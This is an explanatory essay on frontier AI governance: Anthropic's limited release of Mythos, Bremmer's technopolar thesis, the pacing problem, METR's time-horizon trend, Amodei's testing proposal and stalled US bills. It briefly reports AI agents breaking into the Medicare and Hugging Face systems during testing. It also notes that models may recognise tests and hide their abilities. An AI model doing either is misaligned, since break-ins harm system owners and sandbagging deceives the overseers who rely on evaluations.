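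Governments usually decide who gets scarce goods that matter to national security, but Anthropic decided who got this model. A hospital or foreign government that it left out had no published standard to meet and no one to appeal to. Still, the alternatives were poor. Releasing the model to everyone would have helped criminals, and withholding it from everyone would have left weaknesses unrepaired. No public body had the information to draw up a better list in time.

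How long such a restriction protects anyone depends on how soon a competitor can catch up, and outsiders had little evidence for judging that. Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos to human research rather than AI assistance. But *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model, quotes Anthropic describing its most direct evidence as the piece it was "least able to substantiate publicly". A rival might reproduce the gains in weeks if they came from one clever idea, but the defenders would have longer if they came from years of accumulated work.

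In July, Fried wrote for the Hudson Institute that governments and developers were competing to set the rules for who may use frontier models. Anthropic had little competition in setting those rules in April, but the American government later showed that it could intervene when it temporarily held back Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

### Are technology companies becoming sovereign?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, calls a world in which companies make decisions like this "technopolar", by analogy with bipolar or multipolar. He used the term in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021) because large technology companies had become geopolitical actors. His *Foreign Affairs* essay of the same year argued that a handful of them rivalled states in influence.

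Bremmer's first premise in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) is that economies, governments and armies increasingly run on digital systems such as cloud computing and satellite networks. Few people would dispute that. His second is that the companies that own those systems exercise a kind of sovereignty over them. He illustrates this with Elon Musk's satellite service, Starlink, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion in 2022. When Ukraine later asked Musk to extend the service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval forces, he refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

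Starlink shows that a private owner can obstruct a government at a critical moment, but that power falls short of sovereignty. Musk could withhold his company's service, but he had no right to forbid Ukraine to use someone else's. He had leverage because there was no good substitute.

Bremmer's third premise is about AI. Advanced models need computing power, data and engineers that only a few firms have, and he argues that these firms alone determine, and mostly understand, what their models can do. METR's assessment supports his view that outsiders know little about the models. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches suggest that the companies understand their models less well than he thinks. His last premise is that AI improves so fast that any rules for it would soon be obsolete.

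Bremmer had developed the AI part of the argument with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, in the 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Power Paradox*. They concluded that governments would have to include the companies in making the rules, because the companies controlled the technology being regulated. This would give the companies a formal share in governing on top of their lead, which is awkward for anyone worried about their power.

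By 2025 Bremmer had revised the thesis. Governments had fought back with export controls, subsidies and antitrust cases, and he now expected a hybrid outcome, with technology firms shaping policy in the United States and the state in full control in China. His 2026 statements are more pessimistic about both governments and companies. In a video published in August, *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), he argued that almost nobody was governing AI, and in *Why AI needs a global referee* he said that the job could not be left to "just the tech companies" or to the US government alone. This position is closer to the view that companies steer AI while nobody governs it than to the view that companies are replacing states as sovereigns.

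### What the companies need from states

Khanna and Srinivasan recount in *The Rise of Web3* that Stephen Walt, another scholar of international relations, responded to Bremmer's original thesis by arguing that nation-states would remain dominant. The case for Walt's view rests largely on the physical infrastructure that AI needs. A data centre is subject to the planning laws of the country it stands in, and it draws enormous amounts of electricity, usually through a grid that officials regulate. Its chips may need a government licence to cross a border. Its owner relies on courts to enforce contracts with suppliers and customers, and on the police to prevent theft of the hardware. Even Anthropic's right to redact METR's report rested on an agreement that would have little force without contract law.

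China has used such powers against its own technology companies. After officials decided that Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, had become too powerful, the Communist Party cracked down on him in 2020 and later brought the whole technology sector under its control. Bremmer concedes that AI needs state support to grow, unlike earlier internet businesses, which flourished with little government involvement. *Digital Disintegration*, a scholarly article on AI and sovereignty, describes states reasserting themselves by restricting chip exports, banning foreign platforms and forming blocs whose members share important technology.

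This is a strong objection to the idea that companies have escaped the state, but it applies much more to some states than to others. The United States can reach the headquarters, data centres and executives of most frontier developers. Most countries rely on American or Chinese firms for cloud services and software, as CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* points out, and could not easily do without them. Australia could ask its lawyers whether the Medicare breach was a crime, but it could not send inspectors into OpenAI's offices in California to find out how the breach had happened.

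Governments' existing powers are also blunt. Cutting off a data centre's electricity would stop a dangerous experiment, but it would also cut off hospitals and banks that use models on the same computers, so a government would hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. A court can punish a company for breaking into a website, and Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, has urged governments to enforce the laws against this before writing new ones. But the company holds most of the evidence. Even the United States can therefore give orders to frontier developers more easily than it can get the information it needs to decide what to order.

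### When the state owned the breakthrough

The government led the development of nuclear weapons, unlike that of frontier AI. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Private companies did much of the work under contract. DuPont, for example, built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. The government paid for the plants, owned them and decided what to do with the bombs. In 1946 Congress put the country's fissile material under public ownership and made information about weapons design secret by law. American officials did not have to rely on companies to tell them how powerful the next bomb would be, and the government usually made any redactions to documents.

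Public ownership solved the government's information problem but not the public's. Most members of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project even though they were funding it, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became President. Nationalising a frontier developer could likewise give officials full knowledge of its models while leaving everyone else with even less than they have now. It would also be a less complete solution than public ownership was in 1946, because fissile material is scarce and hard to make, while anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them in hours.

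Civilian nuclear power is a more useful precedent. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations and know more than anyone about running them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, stations inspectors at every operating plant, where they can watch the work and examine the records. Amodei has proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies in a similar way. Unlike METR, which needed an invitation, the nuclear inspectors have a legal right to be in the plants.

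## Whether law can keep up with the speed of AI

Even a government with inspectors inside every AI company would need rules to enforce, and the models could change before those rules were written. Legal scholars call it the pacing problem when a technology changes faster than the law made for it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives two causes: lawmakers tend to write statutes as if circumstances will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react in recent decades.

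One of their examples is about air pollution. In 1990 Congress set requirements for American states that were stricter the further a state exceeded the federal limit on ozone. It tied the requirements to the limit then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit regularly. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense.

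The technology scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a government could change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify interfering. Once the harms are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that groups with an interest in the technology form around it and resist change.

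A legislature that could pass laws overnight would solve the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know which law to pass. The dilemma also applies to technologies that change slowly. Cars improved gradually, but by the time governments understood what traffic did to cities, millions lived in suburbs they could reach only by car. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) argues that the pacing problem makes the dilemma worse. With AI, the period when change is easy may end before anyone has studied the effects.

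Collingridge thought that control was still possible. He expected people to make mistakes about new technologies, so he wanted them to choose technologies where mistakes are cheap to correct and to keep alternatives available. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars who cite the dilemma often neglect these proposals. Frontier AI does badly by Collingridge's standards because it relies on a few large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure, and he thought that many small units left more options open. But some choices still affect how hard mistakes are to correct, such as whether a company publishes its model's parameters.

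The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that resembles Collingridge's, because the evidence policymakers need may arrive too late. The delay occurs because AI's effects take time to appear, as in Collingridge's dilemma, and also because AI is hard to measure.

AI tests quickly become too easy. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best models answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, so its scores barely distinguish a very capable model from a better one. A model may also have memorised published answers, or may recognise a test and hide what it can do. The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests more realistic tests, methods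 for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. Governments could pay for these now, before they agree on what to regulate.

### How much AI changes while lawmakers work

The EU's AI Act took about 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. Over 40 months, that length would grow about 52-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 1,000-fold if it doubled every four.

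METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's pace of research, publishes a measure of this kind. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period it covered and 130.8 days since 2023. By October, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). At 129 days, the measure grows about 690-fold in 40 months. It grows roughly 3,300-fold at the low end of the interval and 210-fold at the high end, so small errors in the doubling time greatly change the result.

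| Time to make the law | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 20 months | 7 | 26 | 32 |
| 40 months | 52 | 690 | 1,000 |

At METR's latest rate, halving the time it takes to make a law would cut the measure's growth during that time from a factor of 690 to its square root, 26. Faster lawmaking would therefore help a great deal, but the measure would still more than double even if a legislature finished in six months.

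METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the "time horizon", the quantity that doubles. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its more than 100 software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

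The time horizon covers a narrow kind of work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Agents do worse on messier jobs. The people the agents are compared with are more like new contractors than employees who know a company's systems. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours as illegitimate.

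METR's test is already nearing its limit. METR added GPT-5 to its results in August 2025. Nine months later it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Multiplying GPT-5's horizon by 690 gives almost 1,600 hours, about nine months of full-time work, which can't be measured with the present tasks. Growth may also slow before horizons reach that length. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), a forum post, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's October estimate shows no slowdown, but the trend is fitted to several years of data, so a recent one would take time to appear.

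The growth factor also does not measure how outdated a law becomes. A model with a time horizon 690 times as long is not 690 times as dangerous, and a duty to report break-ins within three days would apply to it as well as it does to earlier models. Such growth is much more worrying for a law that lists dangerous capabilities or names a particular test, because the law could be obsolete after the time horizon doubles a few times.

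### Amodei's change of mind

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases an argument for binding rules on this mismatch of speeds. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, which is as long as Congress can take to pass one law.

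Amodei did not always want strict rules. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that future models might help people make biological weapons or act dangerously themselves, but it could not say exactly how these risks would appear or how best to test for them. Amodei feared that a detailed law would require a lot of useless paperwork and miss the worst dangers. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own safety policy. He says that when the list of requirements is fixed, those that matter very little could easily take up 95% of the effort. A statute is also much harder to change than a company's policy.

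Anthropic supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei expected lawmakers to learn from the disclosures which risks were real and later write narrower, better rules. This was a reasonable answer to Collingridge's dilemma because it produced information with little burden while the risks were still unclear.

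Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Mythos can do to computer security. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Developers would need a qualified outside tester to examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei adds that much stricter rules may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

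Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the plan as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic does have an interest in the plan, since a rich company can afford testing more easily than a newcomer. But the plan would exempt developers that train models below its size threshold, and would let the government stop Anthropic's own releases.

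A better objection is that the transparency stage achieved less than Amodei had hoped. His main evidence for moving beyond transparency is a model that his own company built and chose to announce, and he does not credit any disclosure law with revealing the danger. He also worries that the policies now under discussion are at least a year behind the technology. Meanwhile, more businesses now depend on frontier models, which makes the models harder to restrict.

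The comparison with aviation only partly supports his case. The UN panel also points to aeronautics and medicine as industries where independent assessors check safety. But engineers have had a century to learn why aircraft fail, while the panel considers methods for evaluating AI underdeveloped. A power to block releases would also come too late to prevent incidents like the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, which happened during internal use or testing. A law would also have to require safeguards during development to stop them.

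### Laws that do not need to move as fast

Some scholars deny that law has to match the speed of technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the general law on negligence, fraud, contracts and defective products can already deal with most of the harm that new technologies cause. Courts can apply these principles to AI case by case, so nobody has to predict what the next model will be like.

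His argument relies on the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, which Montana tried from 1995 to 1998, is a standard. When lawmakers write a rule, they decide more in advance, and drivers know exactly what is allowed. A standard leaves more for the police and the courts to decide, but lawmakers do not have to rewrite it when cars improve. For frontier AI, a standard might require developers to take reasonable care that their models do not break into other people's computers.

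But developers may not learn what "reasonable" means until a court tells them, and courts can be very slow. Dickinson himself describes a law against computer hacking that Congress passed in 1986 and broadened ten years later to cover practically any computer connected to the internet. Lower courts then disagreed about whether an employee could break it just by ignoring company policy on computer use. The Supreme Court did not settle the question until 2021, when it ruled for a police officer who had searched a database for personal reasons. Dickinson blames the statute, but the case also shows how long courts can leave a general phrase unclear. The same law may now be hard to apply to an AI agent, because it covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", and an agent might break in without anyone intending it to.

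General duties also work best when a court can remedy the harm afterwards. A company can pay to repair a website, but it can't undo an epidemic, and the damage might cost more than everything the company owns. Dickinson wants the law to permit innovation until it demonstrably causes harm. That is sensible for most software but much riskier for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

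Congress could instead set the goals in a statute and let an agency write and update the details. The agency could in principle revise a testing standard every few months, but American agencies must prepare lengthy analyses and expect lawsuits. Dickinson describes how their lawyers cut or rewrite rules to suit the judges likely to review them. Scholars call the resulting slowdown "ossification". Agencies often avoid it by issuing informal guidance, which is quicker but less accountable.

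In 1982, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi doubted that agencies would update old laws often enough and worried that companies would capture the agencies. As Marchant and colleagues recount, he preferred to let judges revise outdated statutes, but judges have to wait for someone to bring a case. For technical standards, an agency with enough staff and a short legal deadline for each revision seems more promising, though Congress would have to exempt it from some of the usual procedures.

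Lawmakers could also agree in advance on rules that take effect when AI reaches a certain point. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, includes "trigger-based adjustment" among its remedies for slow institutions. A law on frontier AI might, for example, require much stronger security as soon as a model could break into a well-defended network without help. Congress would not need to pass another law when that happened.

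However, a trigger is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. Developers would have a reason to keep their models' scores just below the threshold, and a model that detected the test might score lower without being instructed to. Computing power, the threshold in Amodei's plan, is easier to check than capability. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly powerful models. The ozone law had a similar flaw, which suggests that Congress should let an agency adjust the trigger.

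Marchant and colleagues also list as a remedy sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. They guard against obsolete rules and may win over legislators who would reject a permanent law. But renewal needs another majority, and a divided Congress could let a useful law lapse just when models had become more dangerous. Companies that disliked the law would only have to block its renewal. A compulsory review every two years, with the rules staying in force in the meantime, would avoid this risk but do less to force a decision.

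Amodei is also open to "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private organisations to evaluate models and inspects their work. Private evaluators can pay specialists more than the civil service does and change their methods without waiting for a new regulation. But there may not be enough of them yet. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, and as of its last update in May 2026, it had published no results for several recent models, including GPT-5.5.

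Competition among evaluators could also lower standards if developers choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies had an incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis because the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings. Governments could reduce the problem by assigning an evaluator to each developer and collecting the fees themselves. They would still need their own experts to spot bad work. Even the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

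### When slowness helps

Many people see slow lawmaking as a safeguard. Amodei accepts that governments have grave powers and usually should not use them hastily. Dickinson finds that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly prompted wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that laws written in fear tend to protect established companies and discourage experiments. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and Americans argued for years about the surveillance it allowed. If Congress had written a detailed AI law in 2023, it might well have regulated chatbots and overlooked agents.

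But the slowness that helps stop bad laws from passing also keeps them in force once they have passed, as the hacking statute shows. It can also delay useful products such as new drugs, which typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Amodei fears that AI will produce promising drugs faster than regulators can assess them.

Delay is safest when a government can correct the results later, and less safe if a company might release an open-weight model with dangerous abilities in the meantime. At the launch of the UN panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait". He warned that governments and people would have less say in the outcome the further AI advanced without shared rules (UN News, 2026).

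### Speed or will

Delay also helps only if lawmakers use the time to learn. Politics rather than drafting has held up Trahan and Obernolte's testing bill. Congress can move much faster when enough members want to, as in March 2020, when it passed a pandemic relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency. The executive can also act without a new law, as the Commerce Department did when it temporarily held back Anthropic's Fable model.

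Late evidence can weaken policymakers' will to act. Amodei recalls that a few years ago AI looked to most policymakers like another consumer app or cryptocurrency, so it was hard to persuade them to do anything. This explanation for inaction became less convincing in 2026, when Mythos and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents gave Congress plenty of evidence.

Congress has not passed even the measures that rapid progress would not make obsolete, such as the incident reporting that California already requires. This suggests that speed is not the main obstacle. Speed is a more serious obstacle for technical standards, but Congress would not have to predict what unreleased models will be able to do in order to give CAISI the money and the legal right to test them.

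## Divided power in the United States and what it has produced

Worry about AI is common in both American parties. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Congress has so far not put such safeguards in place for frontier models.

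Three divisions matter for AI policy in the United States: between Republicans and Democrats, between Congress and the President, and between the federal government and the 50 states.

The parties also disagree internally. In March 2026 Republicans were split over whether to hold platforms liable for harm to children and how to protect creators whose work AI companies train on, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Democrats were arguing about a moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported signs of division in the administration too.

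Congress has been a weak check on the President. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) found that Republicans who worry about China mostly avoided challenging him over chip sales there. Democrats complained more openly. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four colleagues wrote to the administration, complaining that its oversight of new models was unpredictable, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). But they were in the minority and could not force the administration to answer.

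### How many people can say no

A bill normally has to pass a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee and the Senate floor, and then the President has to sign it. Each of these five stages is a veto point, where one person or body can stop the bill. If a bill had a 70% chance at each stage, independent of the others, its chance of becoming law would be 0.7^5, or about 17%. It would need about an 87% chance at every stage to have an even chance overall.

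In practice the stages affect one another. House members ask senators and the White House what they would accept before writing a bill, so a bill that passes the first stage usually has support at the others. Leaders also package contested provisions with popular or unavoidable ones, so that members have to take both. If every stage accepted or rejected the same deals, the chance of enactment would be 70%. But bargaining can also make enactment less likely. If every change that wins over the Senate loses the House, the chance may be close to zero, even if each stage looks promising by itself.

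In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that a law changes only if everyone whose agreement is necessary prefers the new version to the existing one. Change gets harder the more of these "veto players" there are and the more their preferences differ, but adding one whose preferences lie between those of the others makes no difference.

Suppose AI rules are rated for strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a licence for every model), and present law is at 2. The House wants 6, the Senate 5 and the President 1, and each prefers whatever is closest to its ideal. The House would accept anything between 2 and 10, and the Senate anything between 2 and 8, but the President would accept only 0 to 2, so the law can't change. Abolishing the Senate would not help, because the Senate also wants stricter rules. But if the President's ideal moved to 4, he would accept anything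 between 2 and 6, and all three could agree on a stricter law.

A crisis can break the deadlock without changing anyone's preferred policy. If more dangerous models lowered the present law's position to 0 on this scale, a President who wanted 1 would accept anything up to 2, because 2 is as close to 1 as 0 is.

Tsebelis found support for his theory in Western European labour law, where governing coalitions passed fewer important laws when their parties were far apart politically. Those parties usually vote as blocs, but American legislators often don't, which makes the veto players harder to identify in the United States. On AI, however, Trump is clearly one of them. Many Republicans are following his lead in hesitating to regulate, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, so his preferences affect how Congress votes as well as whether he signs a bill.

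### One proposal's progress

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June 2026, offered people worried about safety more federal oversight in exchange for limits on state laws. Licensed auditors would examine the largest developers every six months, with full access to their records and staff. Companies that broke the rules would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. CAISI would get $300 million over three years, ten times its present budget. States would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Both the audits and the limits on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

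Three Republicans and three Democrats released the draft. Safety groups immediately attacked its freeze on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it into 11 bills to match the committees' subjects, and the House Science Committee approved its share in July. The size of that share is unclear, because Saxena gives 11 as both the number of bills in the package and the number the committee approved. After the split, a dispute in one committee could no longer hold up the other bills. But the split also weakened the bargain, because members could now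 vote for research funding and school courses and leave the safety rules for later.

Those rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which the authors introduced on 23 July, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties by size:

| Developer of a frontier model | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
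|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that the company follows it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether the precautions are adequate |

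The last duty is the most demanding, because a company can follow a weak safety plan perfectly, and an auditor who checks only compliance would have to pass it. The licensed assessor would also examine models the company uses internally but has not released. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use, but would have to explain why in writing.

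The bill would therefore give the government much of the information about unreleased models that it now gets only by consent. But it defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal did far less harm than that, so it would not by itself have justified an emergency order. OpenAI would have had to report the breach if it counted as a "loss of control" of the model, but the bill does not define that term.

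The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials would review this threshold at least every two years, but they could only raise it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with fewer.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December. By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement.

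The November election probably encouraged her, since Democrats had just won the House and could expect better terms in January. The disagreement made a December vote on the safety rules unlikely. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### September in the Senate

The Senate can pass a bill without debate if no senator objects, a procedure called unanimous consent. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act this way. The bill would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, operated by the developer rather than the government. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for prescribing drugs, and proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI.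 Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could cause more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

On 29 September Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had introduced a different bill, the Secure AI Act, in July. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, that bill would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but the agency could not block the model.

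An objection from one senator sends a bill back to the ordinary route, where the majority leader has to find time for it and 60 of the 100 senators usually have to agree to end debate. Headlines that said the objections "blocked" these bills therefore overstated their effect. For Warner, though, the delay differed little from a block in the short term, because he expected Congress to be away until after the election.

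Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was also negotiating his own AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader. On 10 September, people familiar with the talks considered this bill the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, Semafor reported disputes over how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The talks had stalled by 29 September, the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill. Cruz said he was frustrated that his committee could not consider his own bill before the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

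The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Warner told Reuters that the Klobuchar–Cruz bill focused too much on reporting incidents after they happened. Meanwhile, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

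Most of these senators would probably have preferred a rival's bill to no law. But a senator who expects a better bill in a few months has little reason to accept a rival's now, especially if an election may strengthen their party. The simple version of Tsebelis's theory is weak here because its players compare a proposal only with present law, not with what they hope to get later.

### Who may overrule the states

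Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, has caused more trouble in Congress than audits or incident reports. In 2025 Cruz and his allies tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's large tax and spending bill. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans, who held 53 seats, did not need Democratic votes. But Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and in early July the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Still, a party that controlled the White House and both chambers had failed to pass something its leaders wanted.

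Supporters next tried to use the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures, but failed again. The version enacted in December 2025 required intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI models they use, but it did not restrict state AI laws. The civil liberties lawyer Cody Venzke complained that the President was pursuing a policy Congress had rejected "not once, but twice" (quoted in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

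The President issued his executive order that same month. An order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state's law, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out. This one therefore directed agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to limit those states' access to some federal funds, including part of a $42.5 billion programme for building broadband networks. State laws on child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI were exempt, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

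The order also asked the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks to draft a national standard for Congress to pass. Their framework appeared in March 2026. Senator Mark Warner said it took some steps in the right direction but "lacks significant substance" (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework*, 2026). A week later, six Democratic senators introduced a bill to cancel the December order (Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, 2026). Kratsios accepted that a national law would need votes from both parties (Mueller, *White House doubles down on AI bill*, 2026).

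In June Broadband Breakfast wrote that the administration's campaign against state laws had "stalled in the courts", but the events it lists are threats and objections rather than rulings. Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had opposed a related effort by the Federal Communications Commission. The order could deter states even if the administration never wins a case, since a legislature that needs broadband money may decide that an AI bill is not worth the risk.

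#### One standard or fifty

Supporters of a single national standard say small companies suffer most from a patchwork of state laws. Kratsios told the House in January that "deep-pocketed" technology companies cope with it best (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). A startup group quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* calls the cost of complying a complete barrier to entry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also cited national security, writing on X that the country could not stay ahead of its adversaries with 50 sets of rules (StateScoop).

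The argument about startups is persuasive for laws that cover every business using AI, but it is much weaker for frontier safety laws, because a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI development can afford to write a second incident report.

A better case for federal control of frontier models is that a developer trains a model once and then sells it in every state, so a California rule about training also affects people in Texas, who had no vote on it. Two states could also impose incompatible requirements on the same model. Obernolte only partly accepts this reasoning. He wants a federal "lane" for interstate commerce and a state lane for everything else, in which states can experiment.

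Defenders of state authority reply that Congress has passed no laws in the area meant to be its own. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. He also objected that the June draft would turn the "floor" for state laws into a federal ceiling. States could not then respond to a danger that Congress had not foreseen.

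Much of this dispute is about what would replace the state laws. The 2025 moratorium offered nothing in return for ten years of state inaction, while the June draft offered audits and penalties in return for three years. Trahan's rewritten bill gives the states the most room, because they could still pass stricter laws than the federal one. But developers would then face the patchwork of state laws they wanted to escape, so the bill would appeal much less to supporters of preemption.

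### Is party division to blame?

Partisan hostility seems a poor explanation for the lack of federal rules. Few of the main proposals were Democratic bills that Republicans stopped or Republican bills that Democrats stopped.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Republican | Senators of both parties removed it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Republican | A Republican objected |
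| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Democrat | A Republican objected |
| Klobuchar–Cruz talks | One from each party | The negotiators did not agree |
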